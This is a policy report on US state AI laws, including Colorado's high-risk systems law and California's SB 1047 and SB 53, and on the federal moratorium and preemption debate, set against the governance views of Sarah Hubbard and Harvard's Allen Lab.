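# Sarah Hubbard on US State AI Legislation and the Federal–State Divide

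## Who Sarah Hubbard is and how Hubbard approaches AI governance

Sarah Hubbard is a technologist and researcher who works on how democracies should govern new technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). Hubbard is Associate Director for Technology & Democracy at the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation, part of the Ash Center at Harvard Kennedy School.

Several US states have written their own AI laws, and since 2025 Republicans in Congress have tried to override them. That effort lost ground in November 2026, when Democrats won the Senate and looked set to take the House (Rijo, 2026, *Democrats win Congress*). Hubbard has no known signed article, interview or statement on a state AI bill or on whether federal law should displace state law, although recorded talks, podcasts or policy submissions may contain one. But Hubbard's work and the lab's present a view of what AI policy is for,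 and that view bears on who should make it.

### Career and published work

Hubbard came to policy from industry. According to a biographical note in an earlier publication by Hubbard and Trivedi, Hubbard led product teams at Apple and Microsoft that worked on AI, machine learning and intelligent devices. Hubbard also worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, and did research with the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab. Hubbard then held two Harvard fellowships, one at the Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Ethics and one in technology and public purpose at the Belfer Center, under the former defense secretary Ash Carter.

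Hubbard helps lead the Allen Lab's work on technology and democracy with Danielle Allen, the political theorist who directs the lab. Much of this work takes place through GETTING-Plurality (Governance of Emerging Technology and Tech Innovations for Next-Gen Governance), a research network of philosophers, social scientists, computer scientists, lawyers and technologists.

Hubbard's signed work on AI is mostly co-written, and its subjects are national or ethical. In *Crocodile Tears*, a paper in the journal *AI & Ethics*, Hubbard, David Kidd and Andrei Stupu ask whether people can trust the moral judgment of AI models. They propose to assess a model on four dimensions:

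- moral expertise
- sensitivity
- coherence
- transparency

In an interview about the paper, listed on the Ash Center's *Allen Lab* page, Hubbard discusses the need for more transparency and human oversight where people turn to AI for ethical guidance. State AI laws often pursue the same two aims, but supporting them doesn't imply a view on which level of government should require them.

Hubbard has also advised the federal government. In 2025 the network answered a White House request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. The announcement, *GETTING-Plurality Comments on White House OSTP AI Action Plan*, carries the names of Hubbard and Allison Stanger, then a senior fellow at the lab. Because the White House asked for the comments, they are not evidence that Hubbard prefers national to state law.

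The network had earlier sent a set of memos to the same White House office under its name alone. According to the Ash Center's *GETTING-Plurality Comments to White House OSTP on National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, one memo sorted AI systems by level of hazard and proposed ways to organize their regulation. Another discussed how to use AI to strengthen democratic institutions and how to protect those institutions from AI. A third, written with the think tank New America, covered growth and good jobs.

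The lab pays a good deal of attention to the states. Its publications include a resource on Utah's Digital Choice Act, a social media law meant to give users more control of their data, a commentary on a California law that makes public deliberation permanent, and a study of the digital tools that Massachusetts towns use to reach residents. The lab's listings for the first two show no author, and none of the three concerns a state law regulating AI systems. Allen's newsletter offers even weaker evidence of Hubbard's views. In November 2025 the social media account of The Renovator (2025) shared a news story about West Virginia lawmakers who opposed federal preemption, but the post does not show that the newsletter endorsed the story, and nothing connects it to Hubbard.

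### How power over AI divides between the states and Washington

States have broad authority to pass laws for the health, safety and welfare of their residents. Congress has the powers listed in the Constitution, and the most important here is the power to regulate commerce between states. AI falls under both, as when a hospital in Ohio uses a diagnostic model built in California and Ohio has an interest in the patient and Congress in the interstate market.

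States can also act on AI without passing new laws. Tech Policy Press' *States Are the Stewards of the People’s Trust in AI* points to state attorneys general and insurance commissioners, who already oversee companies that use AI, and to state budgets, which give states leverage as customers. States can coordinate through formal compacts or less formal agreements between governors. If enough states do this, the result is close to a national policy, even without legislation from Congress.

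Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which says that federal law prevails where the two conflict. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by barring states from enforcing certain rules. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that preemption can also be implied, where a state law conflicts with a federal one or where Congress meant to occupy a whole field of regulation.

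How much a state loses depends on the kind of federal law. Suppose a state requires employers that use AI to screen job applications to tell applicants so, let them correct wrong information about themselves, and hear appeals from those they reject. New America's *What U.S. Policymakers Should Know about California’s and Colorado’s AI Legislation* (2024) describes similar rights in Colorado's 2024 law. Enforcement of that law was on hold in May 2026 while legislators considered a replacement, according to *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026). Now suppose Congress passes a law on the same subject that requires employers only to tell applicants that they use AI.

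| What Congress does | What happens to the state's rule | What an applicant in that state has |
|---|---|---|
| Passes nothing | It stands | Notice, correction and appeal |
| Sets a federal floor: employers must give notice, and states may ask for more | It stands | Notice, correction and appeal |
| Sets a federal ceiling: employers must give notice, and states may not ask for more | The duties on correction and appeal fall | Notice |
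| Imposes a moratorium, with no federal rule | The state cannot enforce it for a set number of years | None of the three |

A floor works like the federal minimum wage, which states may exceed and many do. It helps applicants in states with no rule and takes nothing from applicants elsewhere, but employers still face different duties in different states. A ceiling gives employers one standard. Whether it hurts applicants depends on how high Congress sets it. A federal law with all three rights would preserve them for this state's applicants and extend them to everyone else, though no state could later add a fourth.

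Congress could also divide authority over AI by activity. Future Caucus, an organization of younger lawmakers, reports a debate in which one legislator wanted a shared national framework that would still let states regulate how people use AI. The hiring rule would probably survive, because it governs how employers use a tool. A state law on how companies build and test their most capable models would be less likely to survive. In the same debate, Monique Priestley, a Democratic state representative from Vermont, argued for a federal floor, with states taking the lead above it.

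Unlike a floor or a ceiling, a moratorium need not come with a federal standard. The one Congress considered in 2025 began as a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local laws aimed specifically at AI. The Senate struck it from a budget bill on July 1, 2025, a vote that Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, reads as a clear rejection of the idea. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the moratorium would have removed nearly all state regulation aimed at AI without replacing it.

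Writers disagree over whether to call the 2025 proposal preemption. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes preemption as Congress overriding state laws with national standards, which a bare moratorium does not supply. In line with that definition, AI Frontiers calls the proposal a prohibition with little precedent. R Street calls it express preemption and has the stronger legal argument, since a federal statute that forbids states to enforce their laws displaces those laws whether or not it replaces them. There is also some precedent. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access, initially for three years, without creating a federal tax in their place. But AI Frontiers has identified the difference that matters to the job applicant, who would keep whatever protections Congress provides under a ceiling but only those in older law under a bare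 moratorium.

Older laws can still offer some protection. Later drafts of the 2025 proposal exempted "generally applicable" laws, meaning those that do not single out AI. A state ban on racial discrimination in hiring would still have applied to an employer whether a manager or a model rejected the applicant. But the applicant would have lost the right to be told that a model was involved, and a discrimination claim is much harder to bring without that knowledge.

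### The argument of "A Roadmap for Governing AI"

The lab sets out its approach in the paper *A Roadmap for Governing AI: Technology Governance and Power-Sharing Liberalism*. Because its argument is collective, the paper is better evidence of the lab's thinking than of Hubbard's own opinions.

The paper begins by criticizing the usual approaches to governing AI as "reactive, punitive, status-quo-defending". Roughly, this means that government waits for a technology to do damage, penalizes whoever caused it and tries to restore what was there before. The paper argues that governance should also start from a positive vision of what technology is for, and it proposes human flourishing as that purpose.

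That purpose alone rules out very few AI policies. Nearly every AI company says its products will improve people's lives, and an authoritarian government could say the same of its surveillance system. Allen's political theory, power-sharing liberalism, rules out more because it holds that a just society must give all citizens a real share in governing. If having that share is part of living well, an AI policy that makes people richer or safer but gives them no say over the systems that affect them has failed in an important respect.

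The lab applies the same test well beyond AI. According to the Ash Center's *Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation* page, the lab treats democracy as a standard for designing and judging public policy in general, rather than as a separate policy area. It also holds that institutions and civic habits reinforce each other, because people withdraw from institutions that do not respond to them, and those institutions then respond even less. On this view, a badly designed AI system in a benefits office makes wrong decisions and can also teach applicants that complaining is useless.

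In this approach, government does more than police companies. The lab's primer on "public AI" discusses publicly oriented alternatives to commercial systems, as a counterweight to the concentration of AI in a few firms. The lab's technology program also works on using new tools to improve government, on professional norms among technologists, and on training people to handle both ethics and engineering.

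In the hiring example, notice, correction and appeal are mostly reactive, since correction helps only once an employer holds wrong data and appeal only once it has rejected someone. New America raised a similar worry about Colorado's law, suggesting that appeal rights might do less to prevent discrimination. A legislature that took the *Roadmap* seriously might keep those rights and add earlier measures, perhaps a role for workers in deciding whether an employer adopts the system, or public money for hiring tools that outsiders can inspect. The *Roadmap*'s vision is hard to enforce, though, because a court can more easily establish whether an employer sent a notice than whether a hiring system advances human flourishing. Someone still has to turn that vision into duties specific enough to enforce.

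The theory also doesn't specify which government should do this. The Ash Center's summary of the *Roadmap* mentions neither the states nor Congress, and power-sharing liberalism can support action by either. State legislatures are smaller and closer to the people they represent, which gives residents more chances to influence a rule. But a large state's AI law can change products across the country, including for people who had no vote in that state, and residents of a state that never acts may get no protection at all. A federal floor addresses much of this problem while preserving residents' influence over state rules. A moratorium with no federal rule is the hardest option to reconcile with the theory, because it stops citizens from acting on AI through fifty state governments and gives them no new way to act. Its defenders could reply that citizens also elect Congress, and may choose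 through it to leave a young technology alone for a while.

People close to the lab have publicly sided with the states. In June 2025 Nathan Sanders and Alexander Pascal, an affiliate of the lab, urged Massachusetts to pass AI safeguards quickly and to defend its right to do so. They warned that a moratorium would paralyze innovation in responsible governance, according to the Berkman Klein Center's summary of their article, *Mass. must resist Congress’s proposed moratorium on state AI regulation* (2025). Six months later Sanders and Bruce Schneier, a security expert who belongs to the GETTING-Plurality network, argued that both parties can support state action because states are in touch with what their citizens want, according to the Center's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025). Hubbard did not co-write either article.

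## States as laboratories of AI policy: Colorado, California and the wider pattern

Hubbard's known work comes closest to state AI policy in *GETTING-Plurality Research Network Response to the White House OSTP Request for Information*. Hubbard, Wagman and Stanger (2025) joined other network members in asking Washington to keep the federal AI Safety Institute, fund public computing infrastructure and press for binding international standards. On regulation, they asked the White House only to consider whether a framework was necessary. They warned that without global standards, safety efforts would stay fragmented and leave gaps for adversaries. The same concern could apply to differing state rules, but they did not make that argument. Their only proposal for the states was a state and local works program for people who lose their jobs to AI. Because several people contributed to the response,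 it is unclear which of these positions are Hubbard's own.

### The laboratory argument

In *Why US States Are the Best Labs for Public AI*, Hubbard's colleagues Pascal and Sanders (2025) argue that states should build and run AI for public services, with safeguards. They point out that people trust governments closer to them. In a 2023 Gallup survey, 59% trusted their state government and 67% their local one. In most states, one party controls both the legislature and the governor's office, which they think gives a long project time to develop. New York has already paid for a university computing center called Empire AI, and Massachusetts has authorized $100 million for an AI hub.

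A state that tries out a benefits chatbot in its own agencies can stop the trial whenever it likes. Regulating private companies is harder to treat as an experiment. The idea goes back to a 1932 dissent in which Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Tech Policy Press' *Don’t Silence the States on AI* describes the process as testing an idea, refining it and, if it works, adopting it nationally. That process depends on four conditions:

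- States try different rules.
- Someone can observe the results.
- Other states, or Congress, learn from those results.
- The effects stay mostly within the state.

In their article on the moratorium for the news site CommonWealth Beacon, Sanders and Pascal use the example of Massachusetts's health insurance mandate, which met these conditions fairly well. The state required residents to have insurance, the share without it fell, and Congress used the scheme as a model for the Affordable Care Act. States have been quick to try different AI rules and to copy one another, but they have produced few results to learn from.

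### Colorado's law on high-risk systems

Colorado's SB 24-205, which passed in 2024, covers AI systems that make important decisions about people or play a substantial part in them. It divides duties between the companies that develop these systems and the organizations that deploy them. Suppose a software company sells a résumé-screening model to a hospital chain. According to LexisNexis' *Continuing Wave of AI Legislation & Multiple State Lawsuits Against TikTok* (2024), the software company must take "reasonable care" that the model does not discriminate. It must also give the hospital chain the information it needs to assess the model. The hospital chain must assess the system's likely impact, manage its risks and publish a statement about the systems it uses. Applicants have rights to notice, correction and appeal. New America adds that smaller deployers and some research are exempt.

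The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, traces Colorado's law to a bipartisan working group of legislators from nearly 30 states, which met under the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) to coordinate their approaches to AI. Many legislatures therefore had a reason to watch what happened in Colorado.

Colorado Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the bill when he signed it, and he suggested revisions before it took effect. In 2025 he supported the proposed federal moratorium, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation*, even though it could have stopped Colorado from enforcing the law. That summer legislators moved the law's start date from February to June 30, 2026, in a special session that *State Spotlight* says the state called partly to deal with AI.

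The law then ran into a lawsuit. In-House Counsel Tracker's *AI State Legislation* dates the events:

- **April 9, 2026:** xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to block the law.
- **April 24:** the US Justice Department intervened in the case, also to block it.

On April 27 the court granted a joint motion to suspend enforcement. The order bars the attorney general from even opening an investigation, and *AI Regulatory Roundup* reports that it also covers any replacement or amendment legislators passed that session. By then, a working group set up by the governor had proposed replacing the law, and the overhaul was still under way in May 2026.

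Two years after Colorado passed its law, nobody had enforced it. Other states could not learn from Colorado whether impact assessments reduce discrimination in hiring, or what they cost a hospital, because no hospital had yet had to carry one out under the law. They could learn something about the politics, such as which duties companies fight hardest, which is useful for drafting a bill but does not show whether the policy works. The case also counts against Pascal and Sanders' point about stability. Democrats held Colorado's governorship and both legislative chambers throughout, and the law was still changed before it was first due to take effect.

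Colorado is not unusual in this. Cooley's *State AI Laws* (2026) found that, as the 2026 deadlines approached, states had changed or delayed many of the AI laws they had passed only a few years earlier.

### California's bills on frontier models

Colorado's law regulates uses of AI, while California's best-known bills regulate the most capable models, whatever people use them for. The two approaches can coexist. Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, argue that governments don't have to choose between addressing present harms, such as biased decisions, and addressing the dangers of more capable systems. They call doing both an organizational problem, and would leave present harms to existing agencies while a new agency or task force tracks emerging capabilities. They have national government in mind, but a state could divide the work the same way.

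SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. The California Senate Judiciary Committee said the bill aimed to set guardrails against the more catastrophic possibilities of the most powerful models. According to Longterm Wiki, developers would have had to test their models for safety, be able to shut them down and submit to outside audits. The attorney general could have acted against a developer whose technology caused catastrophic harm or threatened public safety. The bill's supporters also promoted its plan for CalCompute, a state computing cluster for researchers and startups, in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*

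New America criticized a version of the bill that required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It drew on the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who argues that safety depends on where and how people use a model, so it is not a property of the model itself. Developers who publish their models for anyone to modify can't foresee every use, and a requirement like this might lead them to stop publishing. The argument is persuasive for most harms, but weaker for abilities that are dangerous in almost any setting, such as giving detailed help with building a biological weapon. Developers can test for those abilities before release.

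Just before the bill's fate was settled, Kohler (2024) wrote in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that it had set off a debate about the proper role of government, and state government in particular, in AI. Some members of Congress joined the debate with a letter about the bill, a step The New Republic calls highly unusual for state legislation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His main objection was that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by the risk of their use. It would have covered a large model that answers trivia questions but not a small one that helps decide who gets medical treatment. Wiener's bill used computing power, however, because the state can measure it before a model's release, when the model's risks are still uncertain.

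Newsom then set up a working group whose report informed the next bill, SB 53. The New Republic is suspicious of this process, noting that one of the group's three members, the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, runs an AI startup backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Whatever the motives, California revised its policy after a failed attempt, as a state acting as a laboratory is supposed to do. Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025) makes the more general point that even vetoed and failed bills offer lessons.

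SB 53, also by Wiener, relies on disclosure. Developers of the largest models must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and must report serious safety incidents to the state. They may not punish employees who raise concerns about such risks. The bill omits SB 1047's outside audits and shutdown requirement. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, as an opinion article on Fox News notes.

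In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment compared SB 53 with two similar bills from other states. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which had just passed the legislature, combined disclosure and incident reporting with a ban on releasing models that posed certain risks. A Michigan bill by Sarah Lightner, a Republican, resembled California's but added third-party audits. For a few months the three states had different answers to the same question, as laboratories of policy should. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill in December 2025 only after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53, which had not yet taken effect.

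California has also experimented with how a state makes AI policy. AB 2103 makes permanent Engaged California, which the Ash Center describes as the country's first state-run deliberation program. On May 7, 2026, the governor announced that the state would ask Californians how AI was affecting their work and how the state should respond, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. This comes closer to power-sharing liberalism than SB 53 does, because residents help decide what the problem is before anyone drafts a rule. But in the version of AB 2103 that CalMatters summarizes, the deliberations go ahead only if legislators fund them, and they produce recommendations that officials must choose to act on.

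### How bills spread between states

Several groups have traced how AI bills spread, though no study of the subject lists Hubbard as an author. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, Brookings' *How Different States Are Approaching AI* and Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) give counts of AI bills for 2025 that differ by a factor of five.

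| Tracker | Bills in 2025 | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 1,071 | Bills related to AI in all 50 states, to about the start of July |
| Brookings | 260 | Measures related to AI, to June 27 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 210 | Bills that bear on private companies |

Much of the gap comes from scope, since a bill to study AI in schools would be included in a count of everything related to AI but not in a count of rules for companies. The counts also differ because they were taken at different times. *California v Colorado* (Gross, 2025) cites an NCSL figure of at least 550 bills in May 2025. *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (Free State Foundation, 2026) reports that the NCSL total had passed 1,000 by the end of that year's sessions, and reports more than 800 bills in the first months of 2026.

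Few of these bills become law, so complaints about a thousand state AI bills are mostly about proposals. Brookings found that states had passed 22 of the 260 measures it counted, or about 8%, by late June 2025, although some legislatures were still in session. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counted 99 enacted bills out of 635, or about 16%, in all of 2024.

Some states legislate much more than others. New York introduced the most AI measures in the first half of 2025, while Texas passed the most. According to UDLAP's *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, a Brookings study of 385 bills from January 2023 to October 2025 found that younger, wealthier and more Democratic states lead. But Republican states such as Texas can be active too. If the finding holds, it limits what other states can learn from the leaders, because a rule that works in a rich state with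 a well-staffed attorney general's office may do little in a state that can't afford to enforce it.

The best evidence on copying comes from the ACLU (2026) and Brown University's Center for Tech Responsibility. They used computational methods to analyze the text of 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decision systems, introduced between 2023 and mid-April 2025, and to compare the bills with one another. They found that legislators often borrow and refine each other's language. Shared wording shows that an idea has spread, but not whether legislators chose it because it worked, because it was convenient or because an advocacy group had sent both states the same draft.

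There is some evidence for the last explanation. By October 2024, LexisNexis was reporting on efforts to export Colorado's law and two of California's to other states. One advocacy group, the Transparency Coalition, was already writing model legislation based on a California law. Privacy law offers a more extreme case. *The State of State Technology Policy*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes the Washington Privacy Act as becoming a national standard for state privacy laws. Washington's legislature never passed the act, so other states adopted its text without seeing how it worked there.

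States have also backed away from ideas without waiting for results. In September 2024 the Future of Privacy Forum found that the framework state legislators introduced most often was rules on important decisions, the approach Colorado took. Langehennig (2025) reported in *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* that Texas was considering a bill that built on Colorado's. Texas narrowed its bill before passing it, according to Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025), and the Future of Privacy Forum found that no state passed a law as broad as Colorado's in 2025. Legislators elsewhere may have been right to hesitate, but they were reacting to opposition and delay in Colorado, since the law had not yet affected anyone.

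The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* finds growing agreement among the AI laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025, and offers this as an answer to the White House's complaint that the states are going in fifty directions. This agreement both helps and weakens the argument for states as laboratories. If states settle early on similar disclosure rules, companies have less to complain about, but researchers have fewer different policies to compare.

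### Effects beyond a state's borders

An article in Lawfare argues that some AI laws don't fit Brandeis's assumption that a failed experiment would hurt only the state that tried it. Developers don't train a separate version of their leading models for each state, because a single training run costs millions of dollars or more. If California changes how a company must train its model, people in Ohio get the changed model too.

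In a December 2025 article for the technology site Gizmodo, Sanders and Schneier reply that companies in other industries cope with local rules, and that states can act faster than Congress and closer to the people affected. This answers complaints about cost better than it answers the point about training. A carmaker can sell different versions of a car in California and Ohio, but an AI developer can't easily train a model differently for each state, even though it can vary the model's features.

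Lawfare concedes that the Supreme Court has tolerated some spillover. In 2023 the Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all of that pork came from farms in other states. Spillover also happens when a state does nothing. If California lets a company release a dangerous model without testing it, people in Ohio also bear the risk, though they can't vote in California.

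The objection also applies to some laws much more than others. Colorado's duties on deployers cover how an employer uses a system in Colorado, so the employer can comply without changing anything in Utah. SB 1047 would have reached further because its testing and shutdown duties applied to the model itself. SB 53 falls in between. It lets developers train as they choose, but people in any state can read the safety plans they publish.

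Spillover also makes results harder to measure. Researchers could compare hiring in Colorado with hiring in Utah, if Colorado ever enforced its rules. They can't do the same for California's SB 53, because companies sell the same models in every state. If serious incidents became rarer after January 2026, they would probably become rarer everywhere, and it would be hard to tell how much of the change was due to the law.

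## Federal preemption and the argument about a patchwork of state laws

Hubbard has no known public position on preemption, the moratorium proposals or the complaint that state laws form a patchwork, so the arguments here come from other people. Most of these people were responding to a series of federal proposals that began in 2025.

### Federal attempts since 2025

The ten-year moratorium was Section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill that the House passed in May 2025. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, both Republicans, negotiated a five-year version that exempted laws on subjects such as child safety. A law lost its exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and it was unclear in advance which laws would fail that test.

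Blackburn then turned against the compromise. According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, she said Congress could not block state protections until it had passed federal laws on children's online safety and privacy. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

Opposition to preemption was weaker than that margin suggests. The deal had already collapsed, and even Cruz, who continued to support preemption afterwards, voted for removal. Hung argues that the debate also revealed lasting pressure to centralize authority over AI, and events in the following months supported this. According to DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026*, House Republicans considered putting a moratorium in the annual defense bill that fall, since Congress almost always passes that bill, but they pulled back.

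President Trump acted without Congress on December 11, 2025, in an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The order does three main things:

- It tells the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- It has the Commerce Department list state laws that it considers burdensome.
- It directs agencies to look for ways to withhold some federal grants from states with such laws.

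The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since then. It argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about the order, because a president cannot repeal a state law. An agency can sometimes preempt one, but only with authority from Congress. The order can still have practical effects if it leads to more lawsuits like the one against Colorado that the Justice Department joined in April 2026.

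In March 2026 the White House published a National Policy Framework, which has no legal force. It asks Congress to set national standards in seven areas, including child protection, free speech and the workforce, and to preempt state law. That same month Blackburn released a discussion draft that would write the December order into law. The draft is broadly consistent with Blackburn's objection in 2025, which was to blocking the states before Congress had rules of its own.

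Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first prominent bipartisan draft on June 4. Their Great American AI Act would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that it would also write some existing federal programs into law. The sponsors had not formally introduced the bill by June 29, when Djuric (2026) summarized it in *Artificial Intelligence legislative efforts increase across the US*.

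### What is in force after the midterms

As of early December 2026, no act of Congress overrides state AI laws as a group, so each law stands unless a court suspends it, as one did in Colorado.

The November elections made broad preemption on Republican terms much less likely. Democrats won both chambers, flipping at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). The new Congress takes office in January 2027. The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats could hold 56 Senate seats. That is still short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever passes. So a federal AI law will need support from both parties, as the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) had already said of preemption in June.

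The likely content of such a law is less clear. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two possible coalitions. Progressive Democrats and populist Republicans could join to restrain the large technology companies and slow AI development, or pragmatists from both parties could join to speed up adoption. Either coalition could want a national standard, but they would disagree about how strict to make it. In the Lawfare article *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Smith and two co-authors expect the patchwork to survive the midterms but think a federal standard could follow.

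Voters did not settle the preemption question. Hashim thinks AI decided few people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted both state and federal regulators involved in AI policy. That result counts against a moratorium on state laws with no federal rule, but people who want both levels involved could accept either a federal floor, which states may exceed, or a federal ceiling, which they may not.

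### The case for preemption

The 2025 moratorium's text never stated its purpose, as the R Street Institute points out. Its supporters supplied one, which was to prevent a patchwork. Their argument has four premises:

1. State AI laws differ from one another.
2. The differences are costly.
3. The costs outweigh what states learn by trying different rules.
4. Congress will supply an adequate standard in place of the state laws.

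Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at R Street and one of the best-known advocates of a moratorium, points to more than 1,000 pending measures in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* and warns of "the Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks". But few of these bills become law, and the Future of Privacy Forum found that most of those enacted in 2025 dealt with government use of AI or state investment and put no direct duties on industry.

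The wording of the bills is better evidence of a patchwork. Tech Policy Press' *The Coming Year of AI Regulation in the States* finds that bills following the same framework as Colorado's law still differ enough to create one. A company can't assume that similar laws in two states require the same things. The patchwork premise is therefore true, but it applies to far fewer laws than the bill counts suggest.

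**Differences between state laws are costly.** Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), which campaigns for AI safeguards and opposes the moratorium, grants that preemption would in principle bring consistent rules and simpler compliance. Start-ups have the strongest complaint, because a company with ten employees needs much the same legal advice on a new statute as a company with ten thousand. Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, lists comprehensive frameworks, rules for particular uses and technical duties on developers among the approaches states considered in 2025.

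Reliable figures on the cost of a patchwork are scarce. In a well-known 2022 report, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, estimated that separate privacy laws in all 50 states could cost out-of-state businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years. Far fewer than 50 states have passed such laws, and AI rules cover fewer companies, so the estimate is of little use for judging the cost of state AI laws.

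Estimates like this can also mislead by including costs that a federal law would impose too. If a state requires employers to audit a hiring tool, the audit costs money, but so would an audit required by federal law. Only the extra expense of following several versions of a rule counts in favor of preemption. In the article that the Berkman Klein Center lists, Sanders and Schneier reply that other industries cope with local rules. That shows the extra expense is bearable, but not that it is worth paying.

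### One hiring tool in two states

Suppose a company sells the same résumé-screening tool to employers in Colorado and California. The employers are large enough for the main rules to apply, and the tool rejects some applicants before anyone reads their applications.

Most of the patchwork complaints concern Colorado's law as passed in 2024, although Djuric reports that the state had revised key provisions by June 2026. California has no single equivalent. Its civil rights regulations on automated hiring took effect in October 2025, and from January 1, 2027, employers must comply with its privacy agency's rules on automated decisions.

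| Subject | Colorado's 2024 law | California's rules | Effect of selling in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Seller and employer must take reasonable care to prevent it | Employer is liable for it, and the seller may be too if it screens on the employer's behalf | Mostly overlap |
| Notice | Employer tells applicants about the tool | The same, under the privacy rules | Overlap, with different required wording |
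| Risk | Employer completes an impact assessment | Employer completes a privacy risk assessment | Partial overlap |
| Wrong data | Rejected applicants can correct it | Applicants can correct it under general privacy law | Overlap |
| Explanation | Employer gives the main reasons for a rejection | Applicants can ask how the tool reached its result | Partial overlap |
| Human review | Applicants can appeal, where feasible | Applicants can opt out of the tool, unless the employer offers a human appeal or meets another exception | The duties fit together |
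| Records | Employer keeps impact assessments for three years after it last uses the tool | Employer keeps hiring records, including the tool's data, for four years | They add up |

An employer can obey either state's law without breaking the other's. It could give every applicant a notice that meets both sets of requirements and keep each record for the longer period. If it sets up a proper appeal with human review for Colorado, it can offer the same appeal in California, and then need not let applicants there opt out.

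The extra work comes from differences between the states' laws. The employer may need two assessments, because Colorado's covers discrimination and the one under California's privacy rules covers risks to personal information. The laws also apply to different systems. California's privacy rules cover systems that replace or substantially replace human judgment, while Colorado's law covers any system that is a substantial factor in the decision. If a recruiter seriously reviews every application and uses the tool's ranking as one input, the tool may fall outside California's privacy rules but could still fall under Colorado's law. California's civil rights rules would apply either way. The seller needs a lawyer to work this out, and needs one again when a third state passes its own version.

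This burden is real but modest when only two states are involved, and much of it would remain under a federal law that protected applicants equally well. It was also partly hypothetical in 2026, because Colorado's 2024 law was on hold and California's privacy rules on automated decisions had not yet taken effect for employers.

The example does not represent every kind of AI law. A developer would face a real conflict if two states required incompatible safety measures during the training of a frontier model. California's and New York's laws on such models are similar, so the risk comes more from future laws than from these two.

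### Whether Congress would do better

**The harms outweigh what states learn.** Thierer argues that a patchwork damages investment, competition and business formation. These harms are hard to measure, partly because nobody can count companies that never started. The supposed benefits have also been slow to appear, since Colorado's law produced no results in its first two years. A supporter of preemption can therefore fairly ask what the country has learned from the states that justifies these harms.

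But the federal government now helps stop these state experiments from producing results, as when it intervened against Colorado's law. Treating state laws as experiments also leaves out the people they are meant to protect. A rule that lets a rejected applicant correct a false criminal record helps that applicant even if other states learn nothing from it.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium* makes a case for a narrow moratorium on state laws that constrain AI developers, while leaving states free to pass whatever laws they like on harmful uses. This division is sensible because rules on use have fewer effects beyond a state's borders. It works less well for the seller of the hiring tool, who is also a developer, so Congress would have to specify whether a seller's duty to prevent discrimination concerns development or use.

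Thierer's case for a moratorium does not depend much on the premise that Congress will supply an adequate standard. He notes that states could still pass rules that apply to all technologies alike, though under such rules applicants might not learn that a model was involved.

Dean Ball, who helped write the White House's AI Action Plan in 2025, takes the need for a replacement more seriously. After leaving government that summer, Ball proposed that Congress block state laws on a short list of subjects for three years and, in return, require the largest developers to publish their safety plans for frontier models. Job applicants would lose out, because the list included algorithmic discrimination, and reading a plan for preventing catastrophes would not help them find out why an employer turned them down.

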